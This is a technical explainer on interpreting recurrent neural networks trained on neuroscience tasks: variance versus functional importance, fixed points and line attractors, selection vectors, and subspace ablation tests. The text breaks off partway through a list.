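# Interpreting functional structure in recurrent neural networks

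## Recurrent networks, variance and function

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a record of earlier steps in its hidden state, the vector of all its units' activities at one moment. Neuroscientists train such networks on the tasks they give to animals, then study them as models of how a population of neurons might solve the same problems. Training adjusts the connections until the network produces the right output, but does not specify how the network should produce it. For this reason, as Sussillo and Barak (2012) wrote in *Opening the Black Box*, people often treat trained networks as black boxes.

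A network of 100 units has 10,000 recurrent connections, and there is no reason to expect all of them to matter. Its hidden state is a point in a state space with one axis per unit, and each trial traces a path through that space, but perhaps only some features of the path affect the answer. A common shortcut is to assume that the computation happens where the activity varies most, which is sometimes true.

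### The network equations

The simplest recurrent network has two equations:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + B u_t)

y_t = C h_t

Here h_t is the hidden state at step t and u_t is the input. The input weights B feed the input to the units, and the recurrent weight matrix W sets how strongly each unit's activity at one step affects each unit at the next. The function tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, and the readout C turns the hidden state into the output y_t. Only h carries information from one step to the next, so an input from ten steps ago can affect the output only by passing through W ten times. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) uses exactly this form and starts every trial from a hidden state of zero.

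Neuroscientists more often write the network in continuous time, with a leak:

τ dx/dt = −x + W r + B u + noise, with r = tanh(x) and y = C r

The vector x holds the units' internal activations and r their firing rates. The term −x is the leak: without any other drive, x decays towards zero over a time of about τ. A computer has to take this in small steps of length dt, which (leaving out the noise) gives

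x_(t+1) = (1 − dt/τ) x_t + (dt/τ)(W r_t + B u_t)

Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, set τ to 10 milliseconds and dt to 1, so each step keeps nine tenths of the previous activation and the remaining tenth is new. In this form, the network carries x from one step to the next, and "the activity" may mean x in one analysis and r in another. Gated networks such as the LSTM and the GRU have a more complicated update, but they also compute each state from the previous state and the current input.

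### Four tasks

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) introduced the context-dependent integration task in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed monkeys a field of coloured moving dots and cued them to judge either the motion or the colour. In the network version, two noisy streams of evidence arrive together with a context signal, and the output must depend only on the accumulated evidence from the cued stream.

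In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit flip-flop memory task, three input lines carry occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own line, so the network needs eight memory states. In practice, these are fixed points, which are hidden states that the dynamics leave unchanged while the input is constant.

In the sine generation task, a constant input sets the frequency of the sine wave that the network must output. Because the input is constant, the recurrent dynamics must produce the oscillation.

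Path integration means tracking position by summing speed. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to run along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials, no cue marked the zone.

Laboratories define the same task differently, and the differences can matter. For context-dependent integration, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019) required networks to output the running sum, whereas Krause and colleagues required a choice based on the sign of the average. A small error in the total makes the running sum wrong but usually doesn't change the choice.

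### Variance in the activity and variance in the weights

Recording the hidden state at every step of many trials and subtracting the mean gives a cloud of points in state space. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the activity's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. Keeping the first k components gives the best k-dimensional approximation to the activity in squared error, as the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) states, but the calculation does not use the network's output.

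In the 100-unit networks of Krause and colleagues, fewer than ten principal components account for more than 95% of the activity variance. The activity was already low-dimensional before training because of how the researchers scaled the initial random weights, so a small number of large components is weak evidence of a learned solution.

The weights have a variance of their own. The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple terms:

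W = s₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + s₂ p₂ q₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a weight mode, with an input direction q, an output direction p and a strength s, the singular value. The mode multiplies the component of the current activity along q by s and pushes the next state along p by that amount. The rank of W is the number of modes with non-zero strength. A rank-two matrix can therefore push the state only along two output directions or combinations of them, whatever the activity. A mode's share of the weight variance is its s² divided by the sum of s² over all modes.

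Krause and colleagues found that the weight variance in their trained networks falls off slowly from mode to mode, so W is high-dimensional even though the activity it produces is not. (They call the output directions of W its "principal components", which makes it easy to confuse weight variance with activity variance.) In the path-integrating networks of Hawes and Nolan, weight variance is more concentrated in a few modes. The two largest singular values of W are on average 5.2 times the mean of the others, although W still has full rank.

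The two measures can rank modes differently because the variance a weight mode adds to the activity depends on its input as well as its strength. Before tanh is applied, a mode of strength s adds variance to the next state equal to s² times the variance of the activity along its input direction. A mode of strength 10 whose input direction has an activity variance of 0.0001 contributes 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A mode of strength 0.5 whose input direction has a variance of 4 contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1, a hundred times as much, with one four-hundredth of the weight variance. The two rankings sometimes agree, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. In Hawes and Nolan's networks, the output directions of the two strongest modes closely match the first two principal components.

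### Function as what changes on removal

Function has to be defined in terms of behaviour, which neither variance measures. A direction in the activity or the weights is functional if removing it changes what the network does on a stated task distribution, meaning the set of inputs and noise conditions used to judge the network. The experimenter can remove a direction by ablation, which means deleting it and running the network again, or by clamping, which means holding the activity along it at a set value. If behaviour stays the same, the direction is tolerated variation.

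Dräger gives this a precise form for the weights. Write f_W for the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network with matrix W carries out, W̃ for the altered matrix and D for the task distribution. The alteration preserves function when

d_D(f_W, f_W̃) ≤ ε

where d_D is some measure of the difference in output over D, and ε is the difference one is willing to ignore. Dräger keeps the input weights and the readout fixed throughout. Fitting a new readout to the damaged network would answer a different question, namely whether the information still exists somewhere in the hidden state.

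Whether a direction appears to matter depends heavily on D, so a finding that it does nothing holds only for the inputs tested. Dräger rewrote W in coordinates that separate each pattern's own persistence from the one-way couplings between patterns, and then deleted one block of couplings. In a 72-unit network that had learned to replay a memorised sequence, accuracy stayed at 1.00. In networks trained on sine generation, deleting the corresponding block raised the error by 2.08, on a scale where always outputting the average scores 1. Those were different networks, but the effect of an intervention can also depend on the inputs within a single network. When Hawes and Nolan clamped the third principal component of their path integrator, it appeared to matter only on trials whose speeds followed a different distribution from the one in training. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization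 of Simplified Models* (2023) reports something similar in transformers, which are not recurrent. Simplified versions of a model could match the original well on familiar data and less well on tests of systematic generalisation.

Being able to read a variable off a direction does not show that the network relies on that direction either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) zeroed whole subspaces in 256-unit networks trained on context-dependent integration and tested whether motion or colour decisions got worse. The effect levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions. Single axes that correlated with motion or colour did not capture the structure the decisions depended on.

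### What a dominant direction might be doing

Despite all this, researchers usually use variance as a proxy for importance, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases*. Mante and colleagues, for example, tried to remove noise from their recordings by restricting further analysis to the first 12 principal components. This is sensible if the activity outside those components is mostly noise.

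Two signals that a network needs equally can differ tenfold in variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small feedforward network to report two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network reported both correctly on new data, and both fed the output in the same way, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one. The network had no recurrence, so the experiment does not show how common such imbalance is in recurrent networks.

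So suppose that one direction dominates the activity of a recurrent network. There are three ways to read this.

- **It performs the computation.** The position along the direction is the quantity that the task requires, and setting it to another value should change behaviour in a predictable way. Hawes and Nolan ran this test on their first two principal components. With these clamped at values that normally go with places just before or at the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track; with values from far away, it did not stop anywhere.
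- **It supports the computation indirectly**, for example by keeping the dynamics stable under noise. Removing it then does damage, but its value at a given moment does not specify the answer.
- **The network tolerates it.** The variation may come from the input, or be left over from the random starting weights or the course of learning, and the behaviour does not depend on it.

Plotting the activity cannot distinguish these cases, so intervention is needed. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023) lists connectivity, the process of learning and stability as possible sources of activity that observable behaviour does not explain. That list includes both activity that supports the network's function and activity that merely does not interfere with it. Intervention can also reveal functions that would be missed by looking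 at variance alone. In Hawes and Nolan's network, the sixth principal component accounts for 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%.

### A two-direction example

A direction of high variance in a network's activity can contribute little to its output, as a simple example shows. Suppose the activity has two uncorrelated directions, with variances 100 and 1 and readout weights 0.01 and 1. Each direction contributes its variance times its squared readout weight to the output variance, so the first contributes 0.01 and the second contributes 1.

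| | Activity variance | Share of activity | Readout weight | Output variance | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large direction | 100 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 | 1% |
| Small direction | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1² × 1 = 1 | 99% |

Keeping only the first principal component would preserve 99% of the variance in activity but remove 99% of the output. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe a standard method for comparing networks that first discards the low-variance components, typically retaining about 95% of the variance. In this example, that step would remove the small direction. The same problem can arise in trained networks. Schuessler and colleagues trained some networks whose two leading components reproduce the output almost perfectly and others whose two leading components reproduce almost none of it.

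The large direction in the example can still affect the output through the recurrent weights. The table doesn't show this because it covers only what the readout takes from each direction at a single instant. Suppose the large direction takes a fresh, independent value at every step, and W feeds it into the small direction one step later with a weight of 0.1 (ignoring tanh). It then supplies 0.1² × 100 = 1 unit of variance to the small direction, which is all the variance the small direction has. The numbers in the table don't change, but clamping the large direction at zero while the network runs makes both the small direction and the output drop to zero one step later.

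Neuroscientists who study movement call a direction output-null when activity along it has no direct effect on the output. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null factors as essential to the overall computation in motor cortex. Inputs can shift activity along these directions without immediately changing the output, yet still affect later output. Churchland, in *Motor Networks*, suggests that the brain may use this to correct or cancel a movement as well as to prepare one. A direction's sensitivity, meaning how much a small push along it changes the output, therefore has to include effects at later steps as well as the present one.

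## Fixed points and the dynamics around them

The effect of a small push on later outputs depends on the network's dynamics, which vary across state space when the units are tanh. Near a fixed point, the dynamics are approximately linear, and linear dynamics can be solved exactly. Sussillo and Barak therefore find the fixed points near the network's trajectories, work out the linear dynamics around each one, and try to explain the network's behaviour from how these linear approximations fit together.

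### Finding the fixed points

Write the network as dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) is the velocity of the state at x under some constant input. At a fixed point the velocity is zero. Running the network until it settles finds only the stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds only those that repel in every direction. Neither finds a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimised half the squared speed:

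q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

This quantity is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. For networks that update in discrete steps, the review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives half the squared distance between consecutive hidden states as the equivalent. The search then goes as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its task and save the states it passes through.
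2. Pick a random sample of these as starting points. One start is not enough, because q can have many minima.
3. From each start, hold the input constant and move x downhill on q.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a threshold.
5. Compute the linear dynamics at each point that remains.

Some searches end where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak kept these slow points too, reasoning that few realistic tasks need a memory to last forever. If the state drifts very little during a trial, a slow point works as well as a fixed point.

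There is no agreed threshold. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which applies the method to a language task, defines a slow point as one with q below 10⁻⁸. *JEDI* (2026), on inferring dynamics from neural recordings, uses a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory task and 10⁻⁹ for data from motor cortex.

### Eigenvalues as time constants

The linear dynamics at a point come from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of a small change in unit j on the velocity of unit i. With time measured in units of τ, it is

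J_ij = −δ_ij + W_ij r′_j

Here δ_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, and r′_j is the slope of tanh at unit j's current activation. A small displacement from the fixed point changes at a rate equal to J times the displacement. If the displacement is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, it keeps its shape and grows or shrinks as e^(λt). If the real part of λ is −0.01, the displacement takes 100τ to shrink to 37% of its size, which is one second if τ is 10 milliseconds. The displacement grows if the real part is positive and rotates if λ has an imaginary part.

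In discrete time, each step multiplies the pattern by its eigenvalue, so the pattern lasts about −1/ln|λ| steps. That is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and about 100 steps for 0.99. Papers that look for eigenvalues "near zero" and papers that look for them "near one" are therefore usually both looking for patterns that do not decay.

In continuous time, a fixed point is a point attractor if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, because the state then returns to it after any small push. It is a saddle if some real parts are positive and others are negative. A line attractor is a line of fixed points, each with one eigenvalue at or near zero and the rest with clearly negative real parts. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue at or near zero points along the line. The state can rest anywhere on the line and returns to the line after a push to the side, so the state's position along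 it can store a continuous quantity such as accumulated evidence.

Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network had 1,000 units, and 600 searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were point attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. The last two had four unstable directions each and "no obvious utility"; the search finds fixed points whether or not the task depends on them. To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the input pulse for one transition from zero to full strength. As the pulse grew stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle and then moved to the other memory, so the saddle marks how strong a pulse must be to flip the bit.

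Sussillo and Barak also tested how well the linear pieces could replace a whole network. A 100-unit network that had learned to output the average of the last two input pulses stored the two values on a plane of slow points. They replaced its dynamics at each moment with the linear dynamics of the nearest slow point. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the value of a new pulse and 0.074, eleven times as large, for shifting the previous value into the older slot.

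### The line and the selection vector

Mante and colleagues used the method on their network for context-dependent integration. With the sensory inputs off, they found two line attractors, one that exists only in the motion context and one that exists only in the colour context. Each has a point attractor at either end, one for each choice. They started the network on a line and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse pushed the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. The dynamics then carried the state further in the motion context, but undid the movement in the colour context.

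Every eigenvalue λ of a matrix A has a right eigenvector v, which satisfies Av = λv, and a left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓᵀA = λℓᵀ. Suppose A updates the state x in discrete time and has one eigenvalue equal to 1, with all the others smaller in magnitude. The right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 gives the direction of the line attractor, because a state on that line does not change. The left eigenvector determines how far along the line an input ends up. Since ℓᵀA = ℓᵀ, ℓ·x stays the same at every step, while everything off the line decays. If ℓ is scaled so that ℓ·v = 1, an input i therefore ends at (ℓ·i)v. Mante and colleagues call the left eigenvector the selection vector.

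A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let

A = [[1, −1], [0, 0.5]]

The right eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0) and the left one is (1, −2). We can now compare a large input with a small one.

| | Large input | Small input |
|---|---|---|
| At the pulse | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| After 1 step | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0) |
| After 2 steps | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.2, 0) |
| After 5 steps | (0.06, 0.03) | (0.2, 0) |
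| Lasting trace, ℓ·i | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.2 |

The response to the large input halves at every step until almost nothing is left, while the small input produces a lasting response of 0.2. If the network makes its choice at the end of a long trial, the response to the large input doesn't affect that choice. But over the first ten steps, the squared activity adds up to 6.67 for the large input and 0.40 for the small one, so ranking the responses by variance would wrongly put the large one first.

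How far an input first pushes the state along the line does not predict its lasting effect either. The large input starts with a component of 2 in that direction, ten times that of the small one. The input (0, 1) starts with no component along the line but leaves a lasting component of −2. This can happen because A is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not mutually orthogonal. If A were normal, its left and right eigenvectors would point the same way, and the initial push along the line would equal the lasting one.

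The second coordinate is a functional direction because it carries the signal that cancels the first. It holds no memory, since activity there always dies away, but clamping it at zero turns the large input into (2, 0), which stays on the line forever. The network then stores an input it should have discarded.

Context can change the selection vector without changing the line. If the −1 in A becomes +1, the right eigenvector is still (1, 0), but the left one becomes (1, 2). Suppose the motion input is (2, 1) and the colour input is (2, −1). Under the original matrix, motion leaves a displacement of 0 along the line and colour leaves 4. Under the new one, motion leaves 4 and colour leaves 0. In a trained network, the recurrent weights are the same in both contexts, but the context signal moves the state to where the slopes r′ are different, which changes the Jacobian. *Elucidating the selection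 mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* linearises networks around a slow point in each context. The example also has the four features that *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* lists for the trained network: one eigenvalue near one and the rest smaller, a left eigenvector that turns with context to stay orthogonal to the irrelevant input, a right eigenvector that stays fixed, and an angle between the two eigenvectors.

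The monkeys' recordings similarly show that a larger neural response can have a smaller effect on the choice. Strong motion in the colour context had almost no effect on the choice, yet it moved the population activity further along the motion axis (which Mante and colleagues fitted by regression) than medium-strength motion did in the motion context, where it had a large effect.

The selection mechanism can work without a line attractor. When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong evidence and without internal noise, it developed a saddle point instead of a line attractor, because it did not have to average over a long time. The network still selected inputs by their projection onto the left eigenvector. The fixed points therefore reflect the task distribution used in training as well as the task.

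Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, asked what other ways of selecting an input are possible. If a pulse moves the stored evidence by ℓ·i, context can change the result by changing ℓ, by changing i, or both. Writing Δ for the difference between contexts and a bar for the average over them, they split the effect into three parts:

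Δ(ℓ·i) = Δℓ·ī + ℓ̄·Δi_∥ + ℓ̄·Δi_⊥

The first term is a change in the selection vector, and the other two are changes in the input, parallel and orthogonal to the line. A parallel change makes the contexts differ as soon as the pulse arrives. The selection-vector and orthogonal changes affect position along the line only after the dynamics have had time to act. Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a train of sounds. The rats all did well but used quite different mixtures of the three changes. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent ended up in only one corner of this range. A mechanism that appears in every trained network may therefore reflect the training method more than how brains work.

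### Slow manifolds in place of lines and rings

Small changes to the weights can destroy a true line of fixed points, and in practice the searches find a row of slow points instead. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object to treating these slow points as an explanation, because the threshold for "slow" is subjective and a linear approximation around one fixed point cannot describe a region that contains several.

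Marraffa and colleagues use spectral submanifolds instead. A spectral submanifold is defined by a fixed point and the eigenvectors with the slowest dynamics there. It is the smoothest curve or surface that is tangent to those eigenvectors at the fixed point and that the state never leaves once it gets there. Close to the fixed point it looks like the flat space of the linear analysis, but further out it bends and can pass through other fixed points. Nearby states converge to it quickly, so the motion along it describes the whole network well. They fit that motion with a polynomial. For a 100-unit network on the task of Mante and colleagues, with the sensory inputs on, a fifth-order polynomial in one variable predicted the full network's path with an error of about 3%.

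In this network, the "line attractor" is a one-dimensional slow manifold whose fixed points depend on the input. With the sensory inputs off, the region where trials start has a single stable fixed point, and the slow points found in the earlier analysis lie on the curve that leads into it. With the inputs on, the curve has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them. The sensory input shifts the unstable point along the curve, and the choice depends on which side of that point the state starts.

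This account of the decision differs from the one based on the selection vector. Marraffa and colleagues found a case where the input vector pointed along the curve towards the wrong choice and the network still reached the right one. On its own, this is a weak objection to the selection vector account, because Mante and colleagues had also found that the initial push along the line does not predict the outcome. The two groups disagree about what does predict it. Both may be right under their own conditions. Mante and colleagues explained how a resting network responds to brief pulses, where a linear approximation should work, while Marraffa and colleagues held the input on until the network settled.

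A ring attractor is a circle of slow points that appears in networks that must remember an angle. In one 256-unit network, the circle contained just two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, joined by two paths. A stored angle therefore drifts very slowly towards the stable point. The network would eventually lose the memory, but the task only requires it to last until the response.

For sine generation, the two methods complement each other. Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point inside each of 51 oscillations, with two unstable directions whose eigenvalues gave the right frequency. But the linear approximation around such a point spirals outwards forever. Marraffa and colleagues found the closed orbit on the curved surface where the growth stops. Its frequency was 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network.

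### Computation as warping

Fixed points describe where the state goes if the input stays constant for long enough, but much of a computation may be over before then. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, analyze the whole trial instead. Suppose an input has strength κ. For small changes in κ, the vector a(t) = ∂x/∂κ gives the change in the state x at time t per unit change in κ. Its squared length measures how strongly the network distinguishes nearby values of κ at that moment. With several inputs, these squared lengths and the dot products between the vectors form a matrix called the metric. As the metric changes over the trial, the space of possible inputs stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. Pellegrino and Chadwick call this warping.

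The vector a(t) obeys an equation of its own:

da/dt = (W diag(r′) − I) a + B du/dκ

The matrix in brackets is the same Jacobian as before, but evaluated along the path the network takes, so no fixed point is needed. In the two-dimensional example, the entry for the large input is 5 at the pulse, then 1.25, then 0.31, and so on towards zero. The entry for the small input's direction stays at 1 if κ scales a pulse of (1, 0).

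In a network trained on context-dependent integration, the entries for the two sensory inputs were roughly equal at the start of a trial. By the time of the choice, the entry for the irrelevant input had shrunk and the relevant one dominated. The irrelevant input is therefore present in the activity early in the trial and mostly gone late, and averaging the variance over the trial would hide this change. In a second task, the network had to store two angles and report them in order. Its states lay on a torus, with each angle running around it in a different direction, and during recall the network compressed the angle it was not reporting.

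However, the metric measures how far the whole state moves, whether or not that movement affects the output, so Pellegrino and Chadwick had to check separately that the readout followed the relevant input. They also acknowledge that different networks can produce the same geometry.

### When the fixed points mislead

A network's fixed points depend on its input, so they keep moving if the input keeps changing. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, studied an extreme case, the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network of 4,096 neurons that classifies an image over 50 internal steps. For each step, Hannagan froze the network's memory and attention and iterated the update until it settled. In nearly all cases there was a single attracting fixed point, but it moved at every step. The state never reached the current fixed point. It was on average 41.4 units away from it, but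 only 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point.

The network's largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15, so every pattern died away fast. But the map was so strongly non-normal that it could first amplify a small perturbation by a median factor of 3.2, which the eigenvalues alone would not show. The network was already stable before training, which mainly added the non-normality. Hannagan leaves open how the non-normality affects the classification.

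A network can also have fixed points that it does not use. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites the finding that networks with very different weights share the same arrangement of fixed points if they learn the same task, but Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, show that the task does not necessarily require that arrangement. Their 40 ordinary networks for context-dependent integration all developed line attractors. They then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that drives the output. These networks also learned the task, but with oscillating activity. They had unstable fixed points but did not store the running total on them, at least not directly. Penalised networks even solved the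 three-bit flip-flop task without holding its memories in point attractors.

The problem is worse for anyone who has only recordings of the network. A line attractor and a functionally feedforward chain can both store an input. In a chain, each activity pattern passes the signal to the next and then decays. With 50 patterns and a readout that sums them, a pulse of 1 gives an output of 1 for 50 steps and then 0, so in a 20-step trial the output is identical to that of a perfect line attractor. But every eigenvalue of the chain is zero, and it has no line of fixed points.

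Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, built an integrator of each kind, adding connections to the chain so that its activity was low-dimensional too. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each and fitted a small linear model to each recording. Both models reproduced the activity very well, and in both the longest time constant was more than 64 times as long as the next. A published criterion requires only a factor of two for an approximate line attractor, so both models qualified, even though the chain itself has no line attractor.

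A model with few dimensions has no room for a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory by putting an eigenvalue close to one. Fitted models seem to mistake chains for line attractors but not the reverse, since the model recovered the true line attractor even from 5% of the neurons. Choosing the model by explained variance makes this mistake more likely, because the usual rule is to take the smallest number of dimensions that passes some threshold, which favours attractors. A line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence of one in the circuit unless someone has also perturbed the circuit.

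In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) tested how much perturbation helps. They simulated three models of a decision that can produce trajectories that look the same: decay to a point attractor, a line attractor, and a system with two stable states. During the simulations, they briefly set one of the underlying variables to a chosen value, which cut its dependence on the past. With these data, a linear model recovered the first two systems but merged the two stable states of the third into one. A nonlinear model recovered all three, but without interventions it failed to recover the transitions between the two stable states. The method's guarantee requires that, for every pair of variables, some intervention targets one and not the other. This condition is easy to meet in a simulation with two variables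 and probably much harder to meet with an electrode that stimulates many neurons at once.

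## Task subspaces in the hidden state and how to test them

Fixed-point analysis starts from the network's dynamics. Another approach starts from a task variable, such as the strength of the motion evidence, and looks for the directions in the hidden state that carry it. A task subspace is a group of directions associated with one variable or one task. Researchers can find one from recorded activity alone, but testing whether the network depends on it requires an intervention, such as removing those directions, and interventions can also mislead.

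### Decoders and regression axes

A linear decoder estimates a variable from a weighted sum of the units' activities. The weights define a direction in state space, and the hidden state's position along it gives the estimate. For example, linear discriminant analysis combines firing rates into one component that can be used to decode a task variable, as Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Targeted dimensionality reduction, the method of Mante and colleagues, instead uses regression to predict each neuron's activity from the task variables. The coefficients for motion, one per neuron, form the motion axis.

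The two regressions can give different directions for the same data. Take a network of two units in which motion m and colour c vary independently and the hidden state is

h = m (1, 0) + c (0.8, 0.6)

Motion affects only the first unit, so predicting the units from the variables gives (1, 0) as the motion axis. But the first unit also responds to colour, so a decoder has to use the second unit to subtract colour's contribution. The exact solution is m = h₁ − (4/3) h₂, which corresponds to the direction (0.6, −0.8), 53 degrees from the motion axis. The two directions differ because the motion axis describes only how motion changes the state, while the decoder has to recover motion from a state that colour also changes.

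Neither calculation uses the readout or the recurrent weights. The network may use motion along one of these directions, along another, or along none of them.

### Sparse component analysis

Regression also requires someone to know in advance which variables matter. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (the manuscript of a paper published in *Neuron* in 2026), developed a method that needs no labels. They reasoned that if a brain or network can combine several computations flexibly, those computations will not always be active at the same time. Sparse component analysis therefore looks for directions along which activity is zero for as much of the time as possible. Leaving out some details, it minimises

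|X − ZV|² + λ₁ Σ|Z| + λ₂ |VVᵀ − I|²

X holds the recorded activity, with a row for each time point and a column for each unit. Z holds the activity of a smaller number of factors, each a weighted sum of the units, and V maps the factors back to the units. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the total absolute activity of the factors, and the third penalises factors whose directions in state space are not orthogonal. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

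Suppose one computation puts the factors at (1, 0) and a later one puts them at (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because V can undo the rotation. But both rotated factors are now active during both computations, and the sum of their absolute values at each moment rises from 1 to √2 (about 1.41), so the second term favours the original axes.

This only works if the computations overlap little enough. Suppose each lasts 100 milliseconds and they overlap for τ milliseconds. On the original axes, the absolute activity adds up to 200. On the rotated axes, it adds up to √2 (200 − τ), because while both computations are active, one rotated factor is at √2 and the other is at zero. The rotated axes therefore give the smaller total once τ exceeds about 58.6 milliseconds. The method then returns one factor for what the two computations have in common and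 another for how they differ. Zimnik and colleagues consider this acceptable, since it may be unclear whether two processes that almost always occur together should count as separate.

In practice, the factors capture nearly as much variance as the same number of principal components. We therefore can't use explained variance to choose between the two descriptions, even though they can look very different. In monkeys pedalling with one arm or both, sparse component analysis found one set of factors for each arm. The factors for one arm were nearly inactive when only the other arm moved, and both sets were active when both arms moved.

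Zimnik and colleagues also applied the method to a tanh network trained on many cognitive tasks. Most of its units were active in many parts of many tasks. One factor followed whichever stimulus was relevant, regardless of input channel. Another followed the upcoming response. After the same stimulus, it moved in opposite directions depending on whether the network had to respond towards the stimulus or away from it. A third changed suddenly at the signal to respond, in much the same way on every task. The principal components did not separate these roles.

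However, the roles are interpretations of the factors' time courses. A factor that rises before each response could drive the response or only reflect activity elsewhere that drives it. Zimnik and colleagues accept that only further experiments can settle such questions.

### Removing one axis

In an artificial network, the obvious experiment is to delete a direction from the hidden state. Saha, Bergen and Khosla did this in ten tanh networks trained on context-dependent integration (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*). They used regression to predict each task variable from the hidden state at the end of the stimulus. They call this targeted dimensionality reduction, but predicting variables from the state makes it a decoder. The regression explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, 76% in colour strength and over 99.9% in context.

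They then ran the networks again, replacing h at every step with h − (h·v)v, where v is the fitted direction scaled to length one. This sets the component of h along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing any single fitted direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The result for context is the most striking, because the task requires the context and the context axis predicts it almost perfectly. But these networks receive the context signal as an input at every time step, so they probably do not need to store it along that axis. The motion and colour axes come from the last time step of the stimulus, while the networks accumulate evidence throughout the stimulus, perhaps along other directions.

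A single neuron can carry a variable without contributing to it. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) showed this with a network that remembered two bits. Its memory consisted of two numbers, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, and these numbers in turn drove the neurons. They added 100 neurons that the memory drove in the same way but that had zero weight in both sums. Recordings would show that these neurons were tuned to the memory. To make the example harder, they also connected all the neurons with random weights about twice as variable as the structured ones. Disturbing the original neurons changed the stored memory, but disturbing the added neurons did not, and the network soon returned to its original state after the disturbance ended.

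This example was constructed, so it shows only that such neurons are possible. Dinc and colleagues found few or no neurons that were tuned to the memory but did not contribute to it in networks trained on a similar memory task. A brain area might have more of them, since it may need to send its results to other areas.

However, an ablation that leaves the network's choice unchanged does not prove that the direction is unused. Suppose two directions each carry the evidence m, and the choice is the sign of their sum. Clamping either direction at zero halves the sum from 2m to m, which leaves the choice unchanged. Clamping both makes the sum zero, which reduces the choice to chance. The network therefore tolerates the loss of either direction alone, even though the pair is functional.

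One way to guard against this is to remove directions in groups of increasing size until the effect stops growing, as Saha and colleagues did for motion and colour. Another is to use a finer measure of behaviour, such as the running total instead of its sign, which would show the loss of even one of the two directions.

### Splitting the hidden state into two subspaces

To find these larger subspaces, Saha and colleagues learned a matrix Q that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates and divides them into three blocks:

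z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

Block A should serve one task or judgement, block B another, and the residual should hold everything else. During training, one new linear readout has to produce the targets for A from z_A alone, and a second has to produce the targets for B from z_B alone. These readouts are used only to find Q. The test uses the network's own output. At every time step, the researchers compute z, set one block to zero, convert the result back to a hidden state with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue.

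They compared three levels of freedom for Q.

- **Units.** Q may only reorder the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- **Rotations.** Q may rotate the axes, so a block can consist of directions that mix many units. The directions stay perpendicular.
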